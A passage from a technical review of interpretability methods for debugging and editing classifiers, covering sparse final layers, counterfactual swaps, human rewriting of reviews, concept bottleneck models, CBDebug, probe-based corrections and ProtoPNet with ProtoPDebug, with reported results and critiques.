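The strongest debugging result concerns two classifiers that detect toxic comments, both built on BERT, a language model that researchers often retrain for classification. Earlier work had shown that the first, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Developers had trained the second, Debiased-BERT, to avoid this.

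Wong and colleagues used LIME to estimate which words activated each feature, then displayed the top words as a word cloud. In the sparse version of Toxic-BERT, identity words made up 27% of the clouds for features that indicated toxicity. In the dense version, they made up only 7.5%, even among the ten features with the largest weights.

Debiased-BERT no longer used identity words as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that indicated a comment was *not* toxic. The dense version's word clouds showed this less clearly. To check, the researchers took toxic comments that the sparse version had labelled correctly and added the word "christianity" to the end. The sparse version then classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic. The dense version did the same for 62.2% of the altered comments, so the flaw probably did not come from the sparse final layer.

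This comes close to a full debugging result, because the researchers found a specific flaw in a model that someone had already tried to repair, then tested it experimentally. Measuring the original bias had required comments labelled by identity group, while the word clouds didn't require those labels. But the researchers read the clouds themselves and already had reason to look for identity words. They didn't give the dense and sparse clouds to separate groups of analysts to see which group would find the problem.

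The check also has gaps. Wong and colleagues don't report how often a neutral word would have changed the label. In their three printed examples, the toxicity score started at 0.51 or 0.52, just above the cut-off of 0.5, so a small drop was enough to change the label. The researchers had selected the comments using the sparse version, so the dense version may have called some of them non-toxic even before the change. They also didn't try to remove the bias.

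### Swapped words and misclassified photographs

A counterfactual is a small change to an input that changes the model's prediction. Wong and colleagues generated counterfactuals automatically for the sentiment classifier. Their program found a word that supported the prediction through some feature, then replaced it with a randomly chosen word that pushed the same feature the other way. For example, it changed "A marvel like none you've seen" to "A failure like none you've seen", which lowered the positive score from 0.73 to 0.31.

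These swaps changed the sparse version's prediction 73.1% ± 3.0 of the time and the dense version's 52.2% ± 4.0. Both figures come from sentences for which the program could find a swap in either version. But the program chose at random among the features that a word activated, regardless of their weights. Many of those features hardly affect the answer in a dense layer, and a person looking for a counterfactual would presumably try the heavily weighted ones first. As Shah points out, changing the prediction is also usually the right response to such a swap, as when "marvel" becomes "failure" in a sentence given to a sentiment classifier.

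A study of ImageNet came closer to looking for bugs, this time with an ordinary ResNet-50. For both the sparse and dense versions, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of classes that shared an important feature. Workers saw the three photographs from each class that most activated the feature. They said whether all six shared a pattern, described it, and judged whether it belonged to the object or the surroundings. They found a pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse version, but classed a smaller share of the patterns as spurious.

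That second result is hard to interpret, because the sparse layer may have relied less on backgrounds, or the workers may have missed more of the cases where it relied on them. The researchers hadn't planted any correlations, so they had no correct answers to compare with the workers' judgements. They confirmed some of the patterns by editing photographs. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse version predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". The same edits sometimes caused errors in the dense version too, but the paper doesn't report how often they did so in either version.

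In the last study, the researchers investigated why the model misclassified particular photographs. For 26% of the errors made by the sparse, adversarially trained network (5,673 photographs), setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. The researchers sampled 1,330 of these and showed workers each photograph with visualizations of two features: the one that most favoured the true class, and either the one responsible for the error or a random one. Workers didn't know which was which, or what the classes were.

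| Second feature shown | Workers said it was in the photograph | Workers said it was the better match |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the error | 70.70% ± 3.62 | 60.12% ± 3.77 |
| Random | 16.63% ± 2.91 | 10.58% ± 2.35 |

People could often see what had misled the model, and the random features show that they weren't agreeing with everything. But a dense layer also has a feature that contributes most to each error, and the study didn't test one, so it doesn't show that sparsity helped.

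Setting the feature to zero is also far from a usable edit. The researchers chose the feature separately for each photograph, after they knew the correct label. They don't report how switching the feature off permanently would affect the model's other predictions.

### One changed layer

The strength of this design is that both versions have the same features, so if people do better with the sparse version, the difference must come from the final layer and which features it selects. Most comparisons between transparent and dense models instead change the architecture, training and accuracy all at once.

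The design also limits what we can conclude from the results, because everything before the final layer is as opaque as it was. People can only read its features through LIME and feature visualizations, which are post hoc tools. If a description from these tools is wrong, a sparse layer doesn't make the mistake easier to notice. So Wong and colleagues compared a dense network with a slightly more readable one, using the same post hoc tools on both.

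The number of features may matter as much as the sparsity of the final layer. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) used small text classifiers with only 30 features and an ordinary dense final layer. Ten Mechanical Turk workers judged a word cloud for each feature. The researchers then disabled the features that looked irrelevant or harmful by fixing their weights at zero and retraining the rest of the final layer. This improved classifiers that had learned from biased or unrepresentative data. Wong and colleagues did not take this editing step, which required no sparse layer. However, reading 2,048 word clouds instead of 30 would not be feasible, and the study had no transparent model for comparison.

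Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (*SPADE*, 2023) independently tested the sparse layer with a planted bug. They trained ResNet-50 to misclassify photographs containing certain emoji, so that it labelled a fox with a heart emoji as a goose. A good saliency map for that photograph should highlight the emoji. They scored ten kinds of map on how reliably each ranked the emoji's pixels above the others, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

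The average score was 91.01 for the dense network and 91.50 for the version with a sparse final layer. The dense network's score rose to 96.55 when the researchers applied SPADE, their own post hoc tool. For each photograph, SPADE makes a temporary copy of the network, keeps only the connections that matter for that photograph, and computes the map from the copy.

This result counts against the sparse layer as an aid to saliency maps, but Wong and colleagues designed the layer for reading a class's features and weights. A saliency map depends on every layer of the network, so changing only the last one was unlikely to alter it much. The score is also a proxy, since nobody used the maps to find the emoji.

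Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also object that an explanation of the retrained network no longer explains the original. This matters only if the dense network stays in use instead of being replaced by the sparse version. In that case, the "christianity" test suggests that flaws can carry over from one version to the other, but someone would have to check each flaw.

Later researchers have tried to make the features themselves more readable. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) criticise the earlier method for keeping the "uninterpretable features of a black-box model". Their model assigns exactly five features to each class, then retrains the network so that the features adapt to the classes that share them. It scored 74.2% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the dense network and 58.0% for Wong's method with five features per class.

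Norrenbrock and colleagues evaluated readability with proxy scores, one of which measures whether bird species that look alike to people also have similar weights in the model. Their own model scored 47.9, the dense network 34.0 and Wong's method 2.5. By this measure, Wong's sparse layer is less readable than the dense one, which is the opposite of the result from the photograph-guessing test. The versions of the sparse layer differ, since Wong and colleagues allowed many more features per class, but the conflict is another reason to run a test in which people look for bugs.

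### Rewriting reviews to change the prediction

A linear text classifier avoids the problem of unreadable features because its features are words. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) compared one with BERT on a task where people had to act on what they learned. Both models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The linear model, a logistic regression with one weight per word, was 87.8% accurate and BERT was 89.8%. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so participants had few useful preconceptions.

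The study randomly assigned 173 Mechanical Turk workers to seven groups of about 25. Each worker guessed the model's prediction for a review, then had three minutes to rewrite the review so that the model became less confident or changed its prediction. Workers could reword the review, for example by changing "My husband and I" to "We", but could not alter the experience it described, for example by inventing rude staff. They saw the model's confidence update as they typed.

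Each worker practised on 20 reviews with explanations and was tested on 10 without them, seeing one test review after every two practice reviews. The explanations highlighted influential words. For the linear model, the highlights came directly from its weights. For BERT, they came from LIME, from Integrated Gradients or from a "student", a second linear model trained to copy BERT's predictions. One group also saw a list of the student's 20 strongest words for each class.

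| Model and explanation | Predictions guessed correctly | Predictions changed, practice | Predictions changed, test | Average fall in confidence, practice | Average fall in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
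| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, student's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly helped people guess the predictions, even for the linear model. If Arora and colleagues had tested only this, as many studies do, they would have concluded that the explanations were equally useless.

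In the rewriting task, while the explanations were visible, the linear model's weights raised the share of changed predictions by 29.3 points over its control group (95% interval 16.5 to 42.1). Integrated Gradients raised it by 8.8 points for BERT (0.6 to 16.9), and LIME didn't help. This favours the transparent model over two standard post hoc tools, though the groups were small. An analyst would normally keep the tool open while working, so these practice results may be more relevant to debugging than the test results.

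Without the explanations, the linear model's advantage mostly disappeared. Its users reduced the model's confidence by about 3 points more than the control group did. The paper's text reports this difference as significant at the 5% level, but its table of effects gives an interval of −0.2 to 6.0 and marks the result as significant only at the 10% level.

The best results came from BERT with the student's weights and word list. In the test phase, BERT's confidence fell 14.3 points more with these than with no explanation (8.7 to 19.9). The student agreed with BERT on only 88.2% of a separate set of reviews, so it is the kind of imperfect second model that Rudin warns about, but people still learned something useful about BERT from it.

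The list of words that the model associates with fake reviews probably explains much of this, because it applies to every review, whereas highlights apply to only one. About a fifth of that group's edits used words from the list. The researchers could have made a similar list from the linear model's weights, but they didn't give one to its users. The study therefore doesn't show whether BERT with a good summary is easier to manipulate than a linear model with an equally good one.

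Participants edited only the reviews. A successful rewrite showed that a prediction depended on easily changed wording, which is useful evidence for someone looking for a flaw. But participants didn't have to say what the flaw was, and nobody tried to repair either model.

Linear models can also help find flaws in data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. One sparse autoencoder feature separated the two well but fired mainly on punctuation, which led the researchers to discover that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A plain logistic regression classifier for the same task also responded most to punctuation, so they could have found the flaw without the autoencoder.

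## Correcting and editing concept bottleneck models

The image features in Wong's study had no names, so people had to work out from synthetic pictures what each one responded to. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem because its designers choose and name the features in advance. The model first predicts concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. If the model predicts a concept incorrectly, a person can correct it and see whether the answer changes.

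Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern deep networks and measured how much such corrections help.

### From photograph to concepts to species

The model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x into a list of concept values ĉ, and the second, f, turns those values into a prediction ŷ:

ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ)

To build a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have one neuron per concept, and trained each neuron to match its concept. People must label the training examples with concepts as well as answers. In their bird classifier, f was a single linear layer with readable weights, but g was still a large, opaque image network.

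Here is an invented example with two species of cuckoo that differ in the colour of their bills. Suppose the linear layer computes these scores:

black-billed cuckoo = 3 × (black bill) + 1 × (white belly)

yellow-billed cuckoo = 3 × (yellow bill) + 1 × (white belly)

The model receives a photograph of a black-billed cuckoo with sunlight glinting off its bill. It predicts 0.2 for "black bill", 0.8 for "yellow bill" and 0.9 for "white belly". From these values it computes a score of 1.5 for the black-billed cuckoo and 3.3 for the yellow-billed cuckoo, so it gives the wrong species. A person looks at the photograph and sets "black bill" to 1 and "yellow bill" to 0. The scores become 3.9 and 0.9, and the model gives the right species. The person had to recognise a black bill but didn't need to know anything about cuckoos.

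Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. The independent version trains f on the true concept values, the sequential version trains f on the values that g predicts, and the joint version trains both parts at once, with a parameter λ that sets the weight of concept errors relative to errors in the final answer. They also trained a standard model, which has the same architecture, without using the concepts.

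They tested these models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. The X-ray models graded arthritis from 0 to 3. The table gives the error before any corrections.

| Model | Birds: wrong species | X-rays: root-mean-square error in the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
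| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard | 17.5% | 0.441 |

In the correction experiments, a program rather than a person replaced the predicted concepts with their true values. On the X-rays, it started with the concepts that had helped most on separate data, and correcting two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, it corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, but took the groups in random order and needed several to make a large difference. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a policy for choosing which concepts to correct that halves the prediction error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 for random selection.

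The independent version benefited most from corrections, probably because its second part had learned from true concept values. Corrections slightly increased the error of a joint X-ray model trained with very little weight on the concepts, because its neurons no longer matched the concepts they were named after well. Corrections also helped less when f was a single linear layer instead of a small network, even though the linear layer is easier to read. Koh and colleagues could not explain this.

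The bird results are probably too optimistic. The concept labels were noisy, so the researchers replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most photographs of crows were labelled as showing black wings, every photograph of a crow was given that label. The "true" values therefore depended partly on the species, which the model was trying to predict. The program corrected only concepts visible in the photograph, but it never made a mistake about them, whereas a person sometimes would.

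The bottleneck also reduced the effect of one spurious correlation without anyone making a correction. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard model misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the three bottleneck models misclassified 48.2% to 49.6%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them. This is an advantage in avoiding a flaw rather than in finding or fixing one.

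### Three operations called intervention

Researchers use "intervention" for three operations on these models. Suppose the cuckoo model also has a concept for leaves, and has learned to treat leaves as evidence for yellow-billed cuckoos because most of its training photographs of that species show leafy trees.

Someone could correct a concept for one photograph, as in the bill example. They could instead set the weight on "leaves" to zero, which would change the scores of every photograph with leaves in it. Or they could delete "leaves" and retrain the model so that it can learn to use other evidence instead.

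Changing the weight and retraining both edit the model, but correcting the bill leaves every weight the same, so the next glinting bill will cause the same mistake. Koh and colleagues recognised this limit and left open how a model might learn from corrections.

A correction gives the model information that it didn't have. If a radiologist tells an X-ray model that there is a bone spur and the diagnosis improves, the model can use expert help, but it hasn't become better at detecting bone spurs itself. To credit the transparent design with the gain, researchers would have to give a dense model the same information and see how well it used it.

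One could object that a hospital cares about the final answer the person and the model reach together. This is reasonable if a doctor reviews every case, but then the doctor could also overrule the model. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, reply that users may not know how the concepts combine to determine the answer. Being able to correct concepts therefore helps the birdwatcher who recognised the bill but not the species much more than it helps a specialist who can make the diagnosis directly.

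Corrections can also help with debugging. If someone changes "leaves" from 1 to 0 and the predicted species changes, they learn that the model relies on leaves. But experiments that replace wrong values with true ones don't test whether people would think to try this.

Editing a single weight and retraining the layer also need different checks. Changing one weight in a linear layer has an exact, predictable effect on one class's score, much like editing a GAM's curve. Retraining can change every weight in the layer, so researchers need to check the model's other behaviour. They also need a control that receives the same extra training without advice about which concepts to remove.

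### Thirty people prune concepts

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether people could choose useful weight edits. They converted a trained dense network into a concept bottleneck model. As in Wong's study, they kept the network's earlier layers and fitted a sparse linear layer with the elastic net, but the inputs to their layer were named concepts.

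To add a concept such as "stripes", they collected 50 images with stripes and 50 without, then trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's vector, c. For a new image with activations z, the concept's value is:

(z · c) / ‖c‖²

This value is higher the further the activations point in the "stripes" direction. Alternatively, they used the vector for the word "stripes" from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, so they didn't need example images.

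Converting a model into a concept bottleneck model can reduce its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. A hybrid version recovered most of the loss, reaching 68.0%, by adding a second linear layer that takes the original activations as input. This layer has no named concepts, so information about a deleted concept can still reach the answer through it.

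Yuksekgonul and colleagues first edited models whose flaw they already knew. In each of ten scenarios, they trained a classifier on photographs with a spurious correlation and tested it on photographs without that correlation. In one scenario, the tables in the training photographs always appeared with dogs. Setting the weight from the spurious concept to the affected class to zero raised average accuracy on that class only from 65.6% to 68.6%. Accuracy reached 75.0% when they also scaled up the class's remaining positive weights to compensate. The hybrid improved less, from 65.7% to 71.3%, probably because its second layer still carried some of the spurious information.

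They then ran a user study with 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers. Each participant edited models in nine scenarios. Each scenario had five classes, and one of them, called the shifted class, had a planted spurious correlation. For example, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, but none of the test photographs of keyboards did.

Participants saw the name of the shifted class and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for it. They chose which concepts to remove, without seeing any photographs or learning how their edits affected accuracy until the end. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per scenario.

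The researchers compared these edits with random pruning, which removed the same number of concepts from the same list, and with two methods that used data from the test setting. Greedy pruning repeatedly removed the concept whose removal improved accuracy most, up to the same number of concepts. Fine-tuning trained the bottleneck model further on examples from the test setting. The shifted-class figures below are the paper's averages. The figures for all five classes are averages of the paper's results for the nine scenarios. Each class had 50 test images, so subtracting the shifted class's share gives the figures for the other four.

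| Edit | Accuracy on the shifted class | Accuracy on all five classes | Accuracy on the other four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 80.3% | 84.8% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 79.9% | 84.7% |
| User pruning | 71.9% | 82.2% | 84.8% |
| Greedy pruning | 74.0% | 82.3% | 84.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4% | 79.9% | 79.3% |

People's edits raised accuracy on the shifted class by 9.9 points, while random edits lowered it, so human judgment clearly helped. All 30 participants improved the models on average, and eight improved the shifted class in every scenario. User pruning had a similar effect on the hybrid version, raising accuracy from 64.2% to 73.6%.

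The last column strengthens the case for editing by hand. User pruning improved accuracy on the shifted class about half as much as fine-tuning did, but it barely changed accuracy on the other classes. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the other classes by 5.5 points, which more than cancelled its gain. More careful fine-tuning might have avoided some of this loss, but the users avoided nearly all of it without any data.

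Individual results varied a lot around the averages. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 52.0% to 78.7%, while accuracy on televisions, which had appeared with fireplaces in training, rose only from 42.0% to 45.9%. Users also beat greedy pruning in three scenarios even though it had access to test data, so it is not a true upper limit. In the scenario with cars in snow, for example, users scored 77.7% and greedy pruning scored 73.7%.

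The study is a better test of editing than of debugging. Participants already knew which class to fix and had been told that some concepts might stop the model from working well on new images. No scenario included a sound model that participants should have left alone.

More importantly, no arm of the study used post hoc tools on the dense network, and even the fine-tuning arm started from the bottleneck model. Someone with saliency maps might have noticed that the original network relied on cats to identify keyboards, then collected photographs of keyboards without cats. The study doesn't show whether that person would have done better or worse than someone reading a list of concepts.

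### Removing concepts and retraining

Pruning can fail when a model has come to depend on the concept that someone removes. The remaining concepts may also carry some of the same information. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, address both problems with a method called CBDebug, which uses a person's choices to guide further training:

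1. A person looks at each concept and marks those that should not affect the answer. The program removes them from the model.
2. The program goes back to the training images and records how strongly each one activated the removed concepts.
3. It gives each image a weight, so that images that go against the spurious correlation count for more.
4. It alters some of the images that follow the correlation, by pasting in or blending in pictures of the removed concepts while keeping the correct label.
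5. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

To calculate the weights, the program makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the labels among the images. Shuffling breaks any link between the labels and the removed concepts. A small classifier then learns to tell original pairs of label and concept values from shuffled ones. If η is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an image's pair came from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is:

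u = η / (1 − η)

The method's main test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. That pairing is rare in the original data but more common after shuffling, so its η is high. One participant's choices gave waterbirds on land an average weight of 7.1, compared with 0.6 for waterbirds on water.

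Enouen and Galhotra ran six debugging sessions with computer science graduate students. The students marked concepts in two kinds of transparent model: a post-hoc concept bottleneck model and PIP-Net, a part-prototype network that compares an image with patches of its training images. They did this for Waterbirds and for a set of cat and dog images in which indoor or outdoor surroundings indicated the label.

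The table gives worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the combination of class and background where it is least accurate. "Plain retraining" means removing the concepts, then training on the original data. ProtoPDebug is an earlier method that penalises a part-prototype network for responding to image patches that people have rejected. It does not work on the post-hoc model.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc model, Waterbirds | Post-hoc model, cats and dogs |
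|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Removal only | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Plain retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 ± 1.9 | 52.4 ± 1.4 | – | – |
| CBDebug, weights only | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

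CBDebug beat plain retraining in all four cases, by 4.0 to 18.7 points, and beat ProtoPDebug in both cases where the researchers could use it. But the standard deviations are large, especially for the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, where the weights alone did slightly better than the full method.

Removal on its own made the post-hoc model much worse, which seems to conflict with the results of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that their post-hoc models used only about 10 to 30 concepts, which left few for the model to use after removal. PIP-Net used 100 to 200, and removal harmed it less. The edits were also broader, because the students removed a concept from every class, while Yuksekgonul's participants removed it from only one.

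Plain retraining often reintroduced the same flaw through different concepts. After the students had removed background concepts from the Waterbirds model, it learned to use "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. With CBDebug, none of the five most important concepts for either class described a background. But the waterbird list now included "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape", which are odd signs of a waterbird, so a person reading it might reasonably want to debug the model again.

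The students didn't always agree about which concepts to remove. Pairs who examined the same PIP-Net model agreed on 97.9% of concepts for Waterbirds and 82.4% for cats and dogs, but average agreement for the post-hoc model was only 51.4% and 44.8%, respectively. The students also knew they were looking for spurious concepts, and the researchers had added some likely candidates to the post-hoc model's list.

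The language model GPT-3.5-turbo could also choose which concepts to remove. When it did this for a hair-colour classifier, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

It is also unclear how much the human choices added. Enouen and Galhotra tried Learning from Failure on PIP-Net. The method takes no human advice and uses the course of training to estimate which images go against a shortcut. It scored 75.4 ± 0.8 on Waterbirds, 4.0 points below CBDebug, and 56.0 ± 1.4 on cats and dogs, 1.3 points below. The heart-attack study raised the same doubt about editing a GAM.

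This study did not use post hoc tools on a dense network either. Enouen and Galhotra say their framework could extend to such tools, for example by treating individual neurons as concepts. An analyst could then mark suspicious neurons in a dense network and apply the same weighting and retraining, which would make a good direct comparison.

### Corrections inside a dense network

Laguna and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They corrected concepts for individual inputs in concept bottleneck models and dense networks on the same task, and compared the results using the same measure of success.

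Koh and colleagues had doubted that this was possible. They trained linear probes, small classifiers that predict a concept from a network's activations, on their standard bird model. The probes got 9.3% of concepts wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. They argued that even with an accurate probe, it wouldn't be clear how to change the activations to alter the network's representation of one concept.

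Laguna and colleagues turned that second problem into a search. First, they train a probe q on a small set of examples with concept labels. When a person supplies corrected concept values c′, a program looks for new activations z′ that the probe reads as c′ but that stay close to the original activations z:

minimise over z′:  λ L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the person's values, d is the distance between the two sets of activations, and λ sets the balance between these two terms. (This λ is unrelated to the one in Koh's joint training.) The program then runs z′ through the rest of the network to get a new answer. For the cuckoo, it would look for the smallest change to the activations that makes the probe read "black bill", then let the network finish classifying the photograph.

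They also tried fine-tuning the dense network to make better use of corrections. During fine-tuning, they corrected half the concepts at random and adjusted only the layers after the edited activations to bring the network's new answer closer to the true one.

| Data | Dense network with a probe | Dense network after fine-tuning for corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with every relevant concept labelled | Benefits much less from corrections than the bottleneck model | About equal to the bottleneck model |
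| Synthetic, with 30 of 120 relevant concepts labelled | Better than the bottleneck model | Better than the bottleneck model, and benefits more from corrections than before fine-tuning |
| Animals (50 species) | Benefits from corrections | Better than the bottleneck model |
| Birds (200 species) | Benefits from corrections | Benefits considerably more than before, though the bottleneck model also does very well |
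| Chest X-rays (two hospitals) | Does not benefit from corrections | Better than the bottleneck model |

The bottleneck model has a clear advantage over an ordinary dense network when its concepts contain everything needed for the answer. When important concepts are missing, it discards information that a dense network can still use. The chest X-rays may be a realistic example. Before any corrections, the bottleneck model scored 0.765 at ranking X-rays with a reported finding above those without, compared with 0.789 for the dense network and 0.808 for the fine-tuned network.

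Fine-tuning a dense model removes most of the bottleneck model's advantage, but the fine-tuned network has learned from concept labels, so it is no longer a dense model trained only for performance. It does need far fewer of these labels than a bottleneck model. In one synthetic experiment, corrections still had a strong effect with only 0.5% of the original labelled examples, while a bottleneck model trained on equally few did worse.

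Laguna and colleagues also included a version of the control needed to evaluate corrections. They fine-tuned a dense network to take the concept values as extra inputs, alongside its activations. On the synthetic data with missing concepts, this network gained less from the true values than the dense network with a probe did. The benefit of supplying correct values therefore depends on how the network receives them.

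The probe method is sensitive to its settings. When λ was 0.4, many of the edited activations fell outside the range the network normally produces, and the main experiments used a λ of 0.8, which pushes them further. An untuned network has not been trained on such activations, which is the problem Madsen's validity condition describes. Fine-tuning trains the network on them, which may explain part of its success. The distance measure also mattered. With cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors but not their lengths, corrections slightly lowered the untuned network's ranking score on the animals.

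The comparison has a more basic limit as a test of debugging or editing, because a program supplied the true concept values, nobody looked for a flaw, and each correction applied to only one input. The chest X-ray task is an extreme case. The model predicted whether a radiologist had reported any finding, and the 13 concepts included pneumonia, fracture and other possible findings, so a doctor who could correct all of them would have little need for the prediction.

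Later work has mostly refined the same kind of test. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for concept bottleneck models, limits how many concepts a user may correct and measures how much the model's performance improves. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tracks the error as corrections accumulate, following Koh's procedure. On two of its datasets, corrections made little difference because the concepts were weak predictors of the answer.

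Other results suggest that making these models more accurate can make them harder to correct. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number, which lets them match the accuracy of dense networks. But *V-CEM* (2025) found that they respond poorly to corrections on data unlike their training data, where a user would probably need to correct them most. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that when less information bypasses the concepts, right corrections help more, but wrong ones also do more harm. Experiments that always supply the true concept values can't measure that harm.

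*Intervening in Black Box* (2025) comes closer to lasting edits of a dense network. It builds a concept bottleneck model that approximates the network, looks for faulty concepts behind the classes the network confuses, and replaces them. It then measures the dense network's accuracy before and after, including on classes it did not try to fix. The method uses the bottleneck model as a post hoc tool, so it combines the two approaches rather than comparing them.

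## Part-prototype networks and saliency maps in human studies

A part-prototype network needs only ordinary class labels, whereas a concept bottleneck model needs people to name the concepts and usually to label examples of them. The part-prototype network stores small patches of its training photographs, called prototypes, and scores a new photograph by how closely parts of it resemble the prototypes. Someone debugging a bird classifier can look through the prototypes for one that shows sky or a watermark instead of a bird.

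Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known part-prototype network, in *This Looks Like That*. Other researchers have since tested how well people interpret and correct ProtoPNets, sometimes alongside saliency maps.

### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. The early layers of an ordinary image network turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds a list of numbers describing one region.
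2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network measures the squared distance d² from the prototype to every cell and keeps the smallest.
3. It converts that distance into a similarity score, s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is close to 0 for a distant match and grows as the distance shrinks.
4. For each class, it multiplies the similarity scores by that class's weights and adds up the results.

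The bird version has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. Training first pulls at least one patch of each photograph toward a prototype of its own species and pushes its patches away from the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so the picture people see corresponds to the numbers the network uses. Finally, it refits the weights and shrinks those that connect a prototype to other species.

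According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, they are usually called interpretable because the last layer is a simple linear model and the decision depends only on the prototypes. However, the layers that compute the grid are still opaque, and two patches that the network represents with similar numbers may not look alike to a person.

Accuracy is less of a confound here than in many comparisons. Across six base networks, ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped bird photographs ranged from 2.9 percentage points above the ordinary version of the same network to 3.5 points below.

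Here is an invented example with two classes, crow and albatross, and three prototypes. The photograph shows a crow flying over the sea. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

| Prototype | Class | Smallest squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow's head | Crow | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Albatross's wing | Albatross | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Patch of sea | Albatross | 0.10 | 2.4 |

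The crow scores 3.0 and the albatross scores 1.1 + 2.4 = 3.5, so the model gives the wrong answer. To fix this, a person only has to recognise that the sea isn't part of a bird and delete the patch of sea. The albatross's score then falls to 1.1 and the model correctly answers "crow".

ProtoPNet already had an automatic rule for pruning some background prototypes. When the training patches nearest to a prototype come from a mixture of classes, the prototype usually shows background, so the rule removes it. This rule would probably miss the sea in the example. If only albatrosses appear over the sea in the training data, the patches nearest to the sea prototype all come from albatross photographs, and the rule keeps the prototype. A person is therefore most useful for identifying background prototypes that do predict the class in the training data.

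### Telling the network what to forget

Deleting a prototype doesn't stop the network from learning the same patch again during retraining. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues address this with ProtoPDebug in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022). Enouen and Galhotra later compared ProtoPDebug with their own removal-and-retraining method.

For each prototype, the user sees the training photographs that best match it, with the matching region highlighted. The user can mark a match as a confound, a spurious pattern the model should ignore, or as a good feature. The program cuts out the marked region and adds it to a list of forbidden or valid patches. A user can forbid a patch for one class or for all classes, because snow, for example, may be good evidence for "winter" but not for "wolf".

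The program then trains the network further with two extra terms in its loss:

forget = (1/K) Σ_y max s(p, f)

remember = −(1/K) Σ_y min s(p, v)

K is the number of classes, and the sums run over the classes y. The similarity score is s, p is a prototype of class y, f is a forbidden patch and v is a valid one. For each class, the "forget" term penalises the closest match between any prototype and any forbidden patch. The "remember" term rewards greater similarity in the weakest match with a valid patch, so one good prototype isn't enough to satisfy it. The user then inspects the new prototypes and repeats the process until none looks like a confound.

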